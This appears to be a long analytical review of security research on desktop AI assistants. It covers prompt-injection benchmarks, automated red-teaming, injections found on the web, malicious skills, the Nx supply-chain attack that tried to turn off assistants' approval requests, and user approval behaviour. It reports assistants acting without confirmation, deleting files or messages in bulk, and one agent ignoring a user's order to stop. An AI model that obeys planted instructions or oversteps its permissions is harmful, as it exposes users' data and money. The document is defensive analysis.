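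This explanation is plausible, but the other products show that it can't be the whole story:

| Product | Tests failed, of 205 | Credential access, of 14 | Initial access, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QClaw | 113 | 12 | 3 |
| AutoClaw | 102 | 8 | 7 |
| KimiClaw | 84 | 2 | 3 |
| ArkClaw | 61 | 3 | 1 |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| MaxClaw | 33 | 1 | 0 |

The six products together failed 31 percent of the credential tests and 24 percent of the initial access tests, a small difference. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini refused every credential request, so stealing credentials is not easier with every assistant. QClaw's weakness therefore probably has more to do with its combination of model and software. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two, because the researchers report QClaw's credential result with Claude Sonnet 4, a model they did not test in the other products.

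A comparison that holds the model fixed suggests that the software matters. With Kimi K2.5 as the model, OpenClaw failed 50 tests and KimiClaw failed 84. The biggest difference was in tests of moving from one computer to another on the same network, where OpenClaw failed 1 of 12 and KimiClaw failed 8.

Not all of the 113 successful attacks were serious. Many asked for information that a person might legitimately want, such as the computer's network settings or a list of its user accounts. Wang, Gao and colleagues count these because they could help prepare a more serious attack. One of AutoClaw's failures was printing a few lines of harmless text in quick succession. Outside the two categories that cover gathering information about a system, QClaw failed 75 of 162 tests, or 46 percent. That is still a high failure rate, and it includes 12 of 15 exfiltration tests.

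The paper also appears to contain an error in QClaw's favour. It credits QClaw with good protection at the point where the assistant runs tools, based on 17 failures in 84 tests, but its own counts for the five categories in that group add up to 47. Seventeen is the correct number for MaxClaw, so someone may have copied the wrong row.

### Searching for attacks automatically

Security researchers wrote the cases in *Your Agent, Their Asset* by hand, so the attack success rate depends on which attacks they thought of and chose. The rate may be too low if they missed a better attack, or too high if they chose scenarios they expected to work. A program that searches for attacks can try many more variations, though it has biases of its own.

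*AutoRedClaw* (2026) used automated red-teaming to poison several assistants. The attacks planted lasting content in OpenClaw's memory file in 53 to 73 percent of cases, depending on which of four models OpenClaw used. With the same models, the rate for another assistant was 10 to 20 percent. OpenClaw's high injection rates therefore extend beyond one team's handwritten cases, but they may not apply to assistants that handle memory differently.

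#### Harm with no attacker

*CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) searches for ordinary settings that lead an assistant to do harm when nobody is attacking it. The search begins with a skill, a harmful action and a fresh OpenClaw configuration. One model suggests changes to the assistant's settings that should look innocent, and other models write them. The assistant then performs a task with simulated tools, and a judge model decides whether the harmful action took place and how unsafe the run was. The program saves every configuration with a score for how close it came to causing the harmful action, then builds on the more promising ones. It tries at most 125 configurations.

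The researchers applied this search to the 473 most downloaded skills in ClawHub, a public collection, with 1,590 harmful actions between them. The search succeeded for 39.2 percent of the actions, and for at least one action in 75.1 percent of the skills. A separate judge rated 91.8 percent of the successful configurations as benign. About two-thirds of the successes involved a change to the list of recurring jobs that the assistant does without a new request. When running these jobs, the assistant tended not to contact the user, so it often went ahead without confirmation. It also sometimes interpreted vague instructions as requests to delete files or messages in bulk.

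The search found at least one dangerous configuration for 39.2 percent of the actions. This does not mean that 39 percent of ordinary configurations are dangerous. If each configuration had an independent 0.4 percent chance of causing the harm, 125 attempts per action would produce about the same result.

The same problem affects the paper's comparison with prompt injection, which succeeded for only 7.8 percent of the actions in a smaller test. Nöther and colleagues conclude from this that a badly configured assistant is a greater risk than an attacker. But they searched extensively for bad configurations and describe no similar search for effective injections, so the comparison favours their conclusion.

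The judge agreed with human reviewers on 98.5 percent of 200 runs. This is reassuring, particularly because the judge was the same model as the assistant. The human check can't show whether real tools would have behaved like the simulated ones. Still, the result makes the baseline in *Your Agent, Their Asset* less surprising, since assistants sometimes do harmful things simply because a request was unclear or nobody told them to check first.

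#### An automated attacker

In DTap, a red-teaming program acts as the attacker. It receives a harmful goal and chooses where to plant hostile content, whether in an email or web page, a tool's description, a skill, or several places at once. If an outcome check finds that the goal wasn't met, the program revises the attack and tries again, for at most ten rounds. The researchers kept attacks that worked against a practice target, such as an assistant built with OpenAI's developer kit and GPT-5.1, then ran them unchanged against other assistants.

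The results below come from 1,998 tests in which the user made a legitimate request and a third party planted the attack. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks each assistant completed in separate tests without an attack.

| Software | Model | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 80.5% |
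| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 36.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 80.8% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 86.3% |

The last column helps distinguish a safe assistant from an incompetent one. GPT-OSS-120B had a fairly low attack success rate, but it completed only about a third of its ordinary tasks. OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 had the lowest attack success rate and completed 86.3 percent of its ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues describe Claude Code as the most robust assistant against both planted attacks and malicious users, but their figures support this only for malicious users.

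GPT-5.2 was less vulnerable in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's kit (35.6 percent versus 46.7 percent). The researchers credit OpenClaw's design. That may be part of the explanation, but they also selected attacks that had worked on OpenAI's kit, and those attacks may suit that kit better. An attacker who practised on OpenClaw would probably do better against it than the researchers did.

An overall rate can also hide large differences between tasks. Against OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, 42.4 percent of the attacks in DTap's "workflow" category succeeded, but none in its macOS category did. Across the assistants, Gmail, WhatsApp and calendars were more vulnerable than payment and shopping services. This is a concern for consumers because email and calendars are among the first services many people connect.

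### Applying the rates to ordinary users

Test accounts make experiments safe, but they are simpler than real ones. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Stripe ran in test mode, every email went to an address the researchers controlled, and the file the attacker wanted was present. A real mailbox holds years of unrelated email, which might make an attack harder to carry out or harmful actions harder for the owner to notice. About half of the 12 scenarios also concern a business or its software, such as refunding customers or granting access to cloud servers. The scenarios with a stolen passport scan, leaked medical notes and a deleted email are closer to the harm a household could face.

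Another reason for caution is that all four models in that experiment now have successors, and newer models often resist planted instructions better. But a newer model does not guarantee a low attack success rate. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna without added defences on a synthetic benchmark, and 64.6 percent of the attacks succeeded. The model also completed only 13.8 percent of its tasks in that test, so the result is a poor guide to how it would perform in a finished product.

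How researchers treat requests for confirmation may matter even more. *Your Agent, Their Asset* counts any pause as a successful defence, whether OpenClaw refuses, asks a question or requests approval. This is reasonable for measuring what an assistant does by itself, but it can't show how much harm would follow if the owner said yes. If *a* is the share of attempts in which the assistant acts without asking, *c* the share in which it asks, and *q* the share of those requests that the owner approves, then

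P(harm) = *a* + *c* × *q*

For Opus with a poisoned identity, *a* is 33.1 percent. The paper does not report how many of the other attempts ended in a refusal and how many in a request for approval. If half were requests for approval and owners approved half of those, the rate of harm would rise to about 50 percent. Poisoning could also make owners more likely to approve, because "your backup location" in a request to send a file sounds like something they set up.

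The same scoring rule gives a perfect score to an assistant that asks before every action, however tiresome it is to use. In the file-protection test, by contrast, the researchers counted holding back a hostile change as a benefit and holding back a legitimate one as a drawback, although the owner would see the same kind of request in both cases.

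## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

In October 2026, Forever Security reported that its software had stopped a coding assistant on a customer's computer from installing a malicious package from npm, a public collection of JavaScript code. Researchers had already identified the package as malware, so blocking it was routine. More unusually, the assistant was following instructions in a text file in the user's Downloads folder, written to look like ordinary engineering notes, according to Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*.

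This attack was blocked only at the last stage, after the assistant had read the file and begun to obey it. The researchers later ran the same file in an isolated virtual machine, where OpenAI's Codex fetched and ran the malicious package. They also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. Such a file can make the assistant change its own configuration, after which the attacker can install malware or steal the user's login token.

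### Why a text file escapes the usual safeguards

Operating systems treat a downloaded program as dangerous and won't run it until the user approves. They don't apply this check to text files because a text file can't do anything by itself. However, coding assistants look for an instruction file in the folder where they start work and follow it as if the user had written it. That file then has much the same effect as a program, without triggering the safeguards for programs.

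Forever Security says a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and its researchers built a page that did so. But nobody knows how the file the company found on a customer's computer got there. The company's summary for managers says that a website can plant such a file and that "we caught it on a real customer's machine", but the company found only the file and did not observe a website planting it. The attack also requires someone to start an assistant in the Downloads folder.

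The company argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the assistants are working as designed. This seems too pessimistic, since an assistant could check for the label that Windows and macOS usually put on files from the internet, or ask before following an instruction file it has not seen before.

About half of Forever Security's customers run a coding assistant inside a Downloads folder, and about a quarter of assistant sessions open a real browser. These customers are companies, and a company presumably counts toward the first figure if a single employee runs an assistant in Downloads. If every company had 100 employees, each with an independent 0.7 percent chance of doing so, about half of the companies would count. The first figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people are at risk, and weaker evidence of the risk to people at home, who may not use coding assistants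 at all.

### Planted instructions on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) examined how common hostile text is on the web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for almost 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. After reviewing the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about the subject, they confirmed 15,387 injections.

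Dividing that total by 1.2 billion gives about 1.3 injections per 100,000 addresses. This is slightly too high, because 3,312 of the injections came from two other search services that the researchers queried specifically for such text. The crawl contained 12,075 injections, or 1.0 per 100,000 addresses. They appeared on 9,676 pages, so about 0.8 pages in 100,000 had at least one.

An assistant that opened 50 random pages a day would find one of these pages about once every seven years. Actual exposure depends on which sites it visits, because the 9,676 pages belong to only 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the crawl. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, but job listing and shopping sites had higher rates even among fairly popular sites. An assistant searching job listings may therefore encounter far more injections than one reading the news.

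The crawl also misses much of what a desktop assistant reads. It contains no private email or documents and few pages that require a login, and the search could not detect instructions hidden in images. A site can show hostile text only to AI visitors. For these reasons, Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound.

Even when an assistant opens an affected page, the planted text may not reach the model. At least 5,408 of the crawl's injections were in response headers, technical information that a server sends with a page. An assistant that reads only the visible page would probably never process them.

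### What the planted instructions were for

The researchers sorted all 15,387 injections by purpose, sometimes giving one injection several labels.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting automated readers, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
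| Extracting data | 13 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption, promotion and data extraction as offensive, so most of the injections are hostile by their definition. Few would do much damage to a person using an assistant. The disruptive group includes 157 injections with commands that could, for example, delete data. With the 13 attempts to extract data, at most 170 injections, or 1.1 percent of the total, might do such damage. Even if all 170 had come from the crawl, that would be only one per seven million addresses. Most of the 170 seemed to target customer-support systems, and nine of the 13 data requests asked only for a system's hidden instructions.

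The 1,521 promotional injections may matter more to consumers, because an assistant that follows one could recommend a worse product and the buyer would have little reason to suspect anything.

All of these count as attempts, since the researchers did not observe any of them affecting a real user's assistant. They tested whether the injections could work by asking 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injections in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. Small models did so in 8 percent of runs when they received the page as plain text, while commercial models whose size is not public did so in 5 of 800 runs across all formats. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

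The summarizing test did not give the models any tools, so it can't show how often an assistant would take a harmful action. It also used whatever wording the site owners had chosen, most of it crude, whereas the attackers in the staged demonstrations revised their text until it worked.

In a study for Google, Brunner, Liu and Pande searched the same public archive and reported similar findings in April 2026. They mostly found pranks, attempts to influence search results and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. The few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated, and one was apparently a website owner's experiment. Some pages contained instructions for an assistant to delete every file on the user's computer, but the researchers thought these were unlikely to work.

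The number of malicious injections that Google detected rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the increase could be large or only a few extra pages. Google expects these attacks to grow in scale and sophistication. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint also found both harmless and malicious injections on live websites.

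### Malicious skills

Installing a skill adds its instructions to the assistant's persistent state, so a hostile skill doesn't depend on the assistant happening to encounter it. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that Koi had found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on OpenClaw's ClawHub. Of these, 335 included instructions to install a prerequisite that was actually Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. Pentera's staged attack used a similar trick with genuine software.

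In a campaign that became known as ClawHavoc, attackers used malicious skills to spread malware that stole saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for AI services. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites an analysis that had linked at least 1,184 of these skills to twelve accounts by February 5. Publishing a skill required only a text file and an account more than a week old.

Two larger counts found much smaller shares of malicious skills. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, scanned ClawHub in April, ran the suspicious skills in isolation and reviewed the results by hand. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, used a similar process on two other collections, which mainly serve coding assistants. One skill they describe offered a calculator, but its script gave an attacker control of the computer.

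| Count | Collection | Date | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, reported by The Hacker News | ClawHub | February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub | April 2026 | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% |

The share on ClawHub fell mainly because the collection grew. The number of confirmed malicious skills was higher in April than in Koi's February audit, although the two teams used different methods. Two publishers accounted for 88 percent of the April total. One had 354 skills, the same number that *ASTELD* (2026) attributes to it in the February campaign. ClawHub may already have marked these skills as dangerous, but they were still in the collection more than two months after Koi's disclosure. By July 15, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable there,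 all labelled malicious or suspicious. The operators of the other two collections removed all 157 that Liu and colleagues reported.

These shares don't measure the chance that a user installs a malicious skill, because people choose some skills far more often than others. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the top 10 percent of skills on ClawHub received 47 percent of all downloads. If malicious skills were mostly obscure, the average user's risk would be lower than the table suggests. But the ClawHavoc attackers inflated their download counts and ratings, so these figures are a poor guide to a skill's safety or its number of victims.

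Automatic scanning helps less than users might expect. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes an analysis of 67,453 ClawHub skills with three scanning tools. Of the skills that at least one tool flagged as malicious, more than 80 percent were flagged by only one, and 0.69 percent were flagged by all three. Some of these warnings may be false alarms, but a skill that passes one scan could still fail another.

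Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May, after the collection introduced scanning. Three could deliver programs that steal data from Macs. A fourth claimed to compare banks and brokerages but always recommended links that paid its publisher, who could change the recommendations after installation. The fifth had assistants pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet for a scheme to inflate a token's price. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

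The fourth skill is probably the easiest for a user to overlook, because a person who asked for financial advice would still have received some. It needed no malware and stole no files, and antivirus software is unlikely to flag a bad recommendation.

Trend Micro found that malicious skills removed from ClawHub were still available in ClawHub's public code archive and on other skill sites. These skills all count as attempted attacks, because the studies counted what attackers had published, not how many people installed it or lost anything.

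### Exposed assistants and stolen credentials

Qi and colleagues describe scans that found more than 900 OpenClaw gateways left open to anyone on the internet, with no login required. The gateway is the part of the program that accepts connections, and the exposed ones leaked conversation histories, keys for AI services and tokens for other accounts. An attacker can take data from an open gateway without tricking the model, so a model that resists every planted instruction would not prevent the theft.

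The scans show what a stranger could have read through an open gateway, but they do not prove that anyone attacked one. The same is true of the data exposure at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. Within days of the launch, a badly configured database had exposed the keys and private messages of more than 32,000 registered agents.

Qi and colleagues report that the makers of credential-stealing malware quickly adapted it to search the places where OpenClaw stores secrets. A thief with a stolen AI key can run up the owner's bill. A stolen token for a connected account can be worse, because it may let the thief read the account without going through the assistant.

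### The Nx attack

The best-documented case of harm happened a year before the Downloads folder report. On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. They stayed available for just over five hours (Kurmi, 2025). Programmers were downloading Nx 4.6 million times a week (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*).

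The malware collected passwords and access tokens by itself and posted them publicly through the victim's GitHub account. It also looked for command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it prompted the assistant to search the computer for files worth stealing and tried to turn off the assistant's approval requests. Unlike in indirect prompt injection, the attacker already had a program running on the victim's computer.

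Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to publish private code from at least 480 accounts. About two-thirds of these belonged to organizations, and the remaining roughly 160 presumably belonged to individuals.

The AI search contributed little to this harm. Wiz found that it stole data in under a quarter of cases. About half of the victims had one of the assistants installed, but many of these assistants were not set up correctly. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received, and Gemini's default limits on which folders it could read stopped almost a quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned nothing sensitive.

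GitGuardian (2025) found a similar rate in its own data. On 366 computers where the malware targeted an AI tool, 95 tools (26 percent) wrote the requested list of files. The two rates measure slightly different things, since an assistant could write a list that led to no useful theft.

The files that the AI search helped steal contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, while the attack leaked more than 2,000 overall. The assistants therefore probably added only a few percent to the number stolen. Wiz had not seen any successful theft of cryptocurrency. Today's assistants can search a computer much better than those of August 2025, but they may refuse such requests more often, so a repeat could turn out better or worse for the victims.

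Attackers have since used the same kind of entry against software that OpenClaw depends on. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* describes how, in early 2026, an attacker stole the publishing credentials for Axios, another widely used package, and released a malicious version. A security product found evidence that the malicious code had run on affected computers, but the guide does not describe what the victims lost.

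### Why confirmed consumer losses are hard to find

These reports contain few confirmed losses to individual consumers. The Nx victims come closest, but they were mostly software developers, and ordinary malware took most of what they lost. The reports document many attempts to use a web page or email to steer a personal assistant, but they confirm no case in which a consumer lost money this way.

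In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July and found 162 in which OpenClaw users described a concrete security concern. Many were about risky settings, such as open gateways or unprotected passwords. The researchers did not check whether anyone had exploited these weaknesses, so the posts are not a count of victims.

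The search may also have missed some relevant posts. Two language models filtered the posts before people read them, and Akhond and colleagues checked 200 that both models had rejected. None was relevant, but up to about 1.5 percent of the rejected posts could still be relevant, at 95 percent confidence. If the models rejected most of the 25,000 posts, they could have missed a few hundred relevant ones, more than the researchers found.

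The small number of confirmed losses could mean that successful attacks are rare. The web searches support this explanation for hostile pages, since researchers found few dangerous instructions, and those were crude. However, both searches used data from February 2026 or earlier. They would also miss carefully written emails sent to a few people, because such messages never appear in a public crawl.

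Poor detection could also explain the shortage, since the emails an attacker makes an assistant send look like the user's own. Someone whose passwords were stolen by a malicious skill might discover the theft weeks later and blame a data breach at a shop. Even companies with security staff can miss an attack, and households are unlikely to do better. When Wiz contacted more than 50 large organizations affected by the Nx attack, the vast majority said they had not heard of it before.

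Even victims who notice a loss may never appear in a published report. Forever Security could trace the Downloads folder attack because a company had paid it to monitor the computer, and few people have such monitoring at home. A bank that refunds a fraudulent payment has little reason to ask whether an AI assistant was involved. If each victim had a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing the loss, identifying the assistant as the cause and appearing in a published report, there would be about a 37 percent chance that a thousand victims produced no report.

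Few attacks through hostile web pages have been reported, probably mainly because such attacks were rare, at least until early 2026. Rarity is a less convincing explanation for the shortage of reported attacks through malicious skills. Unit 42 found that servers from the first ClawHavoc campaign were still active more than three months after its disclosure, and criminals have little reason to maintain servers that earn them nothing. Some people have probably lost passwords or money to malicious skills without knowing that a skill was the cause.

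## What users permit and approve

Most makers of desktop assistants let the user decide what the assistant can access and whether it may take a particular action. *Your Agent, Their Asset* counted every request for confirmation as a successful defence, so its experiments could not measure how often users would have approved the action. Usage data and user studies suggest that people approve a large share of the requests they should question.

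### What people have already allowed

The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, so they describe software developers and not ordinary consumers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 percent of people using the command-line version in June had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Five percent of users let Claude run any command this way, and another 43 percent let it run anything through a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers almost the same. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests turned off.

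A developer may have good reasons for such a rule, for instance when Claude works in a sandbox with nothing valuable in it. Anthropic does not report how many of these sessions ran in a sandbox.

Consumers can also grant more access than they realize. Meta's Muse uploaded the Messages database of *Inc.* writer Jason Aten. In *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS*, Heer (2026) argues that Aten must have turned on Full Disk Access, a Mac permission that gives an app access to nearly all of a computer's files. If so, Aten may not have understood how much the permission covered, or may have forgotten about it.

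Such mistakes are easy to make because users usually no longer see a permission once they have granted it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) used interviews and a survey and found that even software practitioners often understand agents mainly through what they can see.

### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, which does not prove that they are careless. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a person who judged every request correctly would approve 99.9 percent of them. It is more useful to know how many harmful requests people approve, and the only reliable way to measure that is to include harmful requests among those they review.

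Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The other 86.4 percent approved it, though the command never ran.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and may have assumed nothing in a test could do damage. People might be more careful at home. But these testers were probably better than most consumers at recognizing a dangerous command.

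Anthropic published the result to support replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The new Auto default in Claude's consumer apps uses the same kind of check, but the published figures all come from Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence about people who use Claude for tasks such as sorting family photos.

### Confirmation fatigue

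Confirmation fatigue comes from answering too many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as the point at which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Nearly every request is harmless, so approving usually does no harm, while refusing interrupts the work. After enough of these requests, a person may approve the next one without reading it.

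In the tester study, people rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those after 50 or more other requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

People are more likely to reject a request when the decision is larger and comes up less often. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, though they probably reject many of them only because they prefer another way of doing the work.

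Fatigue also leads people to turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the agent acted on automatic approval, which some people choose to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases the request did not make clear what the action would do. Because the study started from reports, it can't show how often either problem occurs in normal use.

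Unclear approval requests are a separate problem from approval fatigue. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script, and even a user who reads the whole request can't tell from it what those commands will do.

*Let the Agent Do It?* found that how closely practitioners watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, how much time they have and how tired they are. This helps attackers who use indirect prompt injection, because the hostile text arrives during a task that feels safe, such as checking a calendar.

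*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems and compares them with five commercial agents. It finds large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. Users of the commercial products often have to choose between approving actions one by one and relying on an automated review they cannot inspect.

### A test with people outside the software industry

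In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested people closer to the average consumer, 113 adults in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar tasks and an airport trip. The session, including questions before and after, averaged about 11 minutes.

The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. One of the seven was to read recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget. There was no attacker, and no real money or data was affected.

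Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an automated review cleared some actions and left the rest for participants to decide, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. The table shows how often participants approved each overreach action when asked.

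| Overreach action | Approving every action | Automated review first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
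| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The phone call to the airport raises the approval totals, although it was very unlikely to hurt anyone. Without it, participants approved 32, 40 and 61 percent of the overreach requests. Some participants may have wanted the travel insurance. Approving a useful extra may not be a mistake, and if it is, it is a much smaller one than approving a dangerous command.

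These approvals were probably not all automatic. The requests described each action in plain language, and people who had to answer all 18 spent about eight seconds on each. They also rejected more than the professional testers did, which could be because the requests were easier to understand. But the two studies also differed in the people, the actions and the number of requests, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of wording.

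The people who wrote their own rules had the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach requests. The percentages in the table exaggerate the difference somewhat, because people who chose "never" did not receive requests they would probably have denied. But even counting every overreach action, including those the rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60 percent went ahead in this group, compared with 40 percent among people who decided on each action themselves.

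Participants reported feeling highly in control with all three designs, so a sense of control over an assistant is poor evidence that users are protected from it.

These studies suggest rough values for *q*, the share of requests that the owner approves, in the earlier formula P(harm) = *a* + *c* × *q*. With a poisoned identity, Claude Opus 4.6 acted without asking in 33.1 percent of attempts. If half of the other attempts had ended in a request for approval, the rate of harm would be about 47 percent at the lowest approval rate in Yan's study, 55 percent at the highest, and 62 percent at the rate at which Anthropic's testers approved requests. None of these people saw requests from a poisoned assistant, so the true rate could fall outside that range.

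### When the request itself misleads

Every request in Yan's study described the action accurately. A real assistant's requests may not, because an attacker can steer the model that writes some of what the user reads, such as a plan or the reason for an action. In Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome, the user approved a reasonable-looking plan that did not reveal what would happen in Google Drive.

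A misleading message from an assistant may also be more persuasive than one from a stranger. Many people have learned to distrust an unexpected email that tells them to install something, but they have less reason to distrust an error message that appears in an app they chose, in reply to a question they just asked. Pentera's false error message relied on this trust. Advising users to read warnings carefully would not help much, since careful readers may be more likely to follow the instructions.

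An assistant may also fail to ask when it should. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to process, and no separate program blocked the deletions until she approved them.

The assistant cannot reword a permission request that comes from the operating system, and the system can block access to a folder until the user answers. Apple's recent changes to the Mac are therefore a useful test of how much a well-designed request can protect users.

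### Apple's changes to Full Disk Access

Full Disk Access is meant to let programs such as backup software copy everything on a Mac. In October 2026, Apple warned that some developers' use of it could put people's files, correspondence and browsing history at risk, and that people might not fully realize this when they grant access. As Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*, Apple expected the risk to grow as AI agents became more capable. Apple also pointed out that a communication app with this access can expose the people its user writes to, who have not agreed to it.

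The new design appeared on November 16 in the second beta, or test version, of macOS 27.3. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, a developer's account of the change, describes what a user has to do to give an app full access:

1. Find the app on the disk and add it to a list in System Settings. Earlier versions usually listed the app automatically.
2. Decline the default button, "Choose Folders", and click "Bypass System Protections" instead.
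3. Click a separate red "OK" for each type of data that the app could reach.
4. Click "Turn On Full Disk Access", which works only after all the acknowledgements.
5. Enter a password and confirm the change.

Heer describes three acknowledgements, which cover messages, emails and photos, and warn that the app could browse as the user, "including bank and medical accounts". Heer compares them to initialling each paragraph of a legal document.

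Apple also divided a second permission, which had let an app control the whole computer. In *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, Hackett (2026) relays a report that users will be able to choose which apps an automation tool can control, for example allowing Mail but not Messages. Assistive technologies, such as screen readers, get a separate category.

The changes apply only to new requests. A person who gave an assistant full access in September keeps that setting without going through the new screens. The beta makes old decisions easier to notice by marking apps that have full access with a permanent red warning sign in System Settings. *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026) reports that the menu bar also lists them. These reminders don't remove the access, and testers were already complaining about another permanent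 indicator, which shows when one app controls another. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes one who found it "super annoying" for apps that already had permission.

#### The criticism from developers

Tsai's main objection was that an app could not tell macOS which folders it needed, or find out which ones the user had chosen. The developer had to write instructions for the user to follow in System Settings. Apple advised people who did not know which folders to choose to contact the developer. This made choosing folders, the safer option, awkward. A user who picked the wrong folder would have an assistant that did not work properly, and might then grant full access to fix it.

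Apple seems to have answered part of this criticism in the third beta, released in early December. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) reports that a feature called Private Folders lets apps request access to specific sensitive folders. *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app* (Neto, 2026) describes the request that appears when an app wants to open the Mail or Messages folder. The request shows how many emails or messages the folder contains and the date of the oldest, and explains that the app will also be able to read future ones. macOS 27.3 was still in beta on December 6, so these details could change before release.

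Tsai also wanted an option to let an app read files without changing them. Private Folders does not appear to offer this, because the access request warns that the app could read, delete, alter and export everything in the folder. This omission is important for a desktop assistant because many useful tasks, such as finding an old invoice, require only reading, and read-only access would prevent an attacker from using that permission to delete the files.

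#### The view that the change is mild

Viticci had feared that Apple would remove Full Disk Access, but he concluded that the new system was better than the old one because experienced users could still click through the warnings, while everyone else could now limit an assistant to certain folders. He also suggested that more people might try assistants from companies they did not fully trust if those companies supported the new settings.

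That would be good for users, but it could offset the security gain. If a folder limit halves the harm an average assistant can do but twice as many people install an assistant, the total harm stays the same.

Heer was less convinced. He worried that severe warnings on ordinary utilities would weaken the message, and gave the example of Unclack, a small app that has to monitor the keyboard because it mutes the microphone while the user types. This would be confirmation fatigue spread over many apps, and the evidence from Claude Code makes the concern reasonable. Still, a Mac user will see Apple's screens far less often than a developer sees requests from Claude Code, so the screens may hold people's attention for longer.

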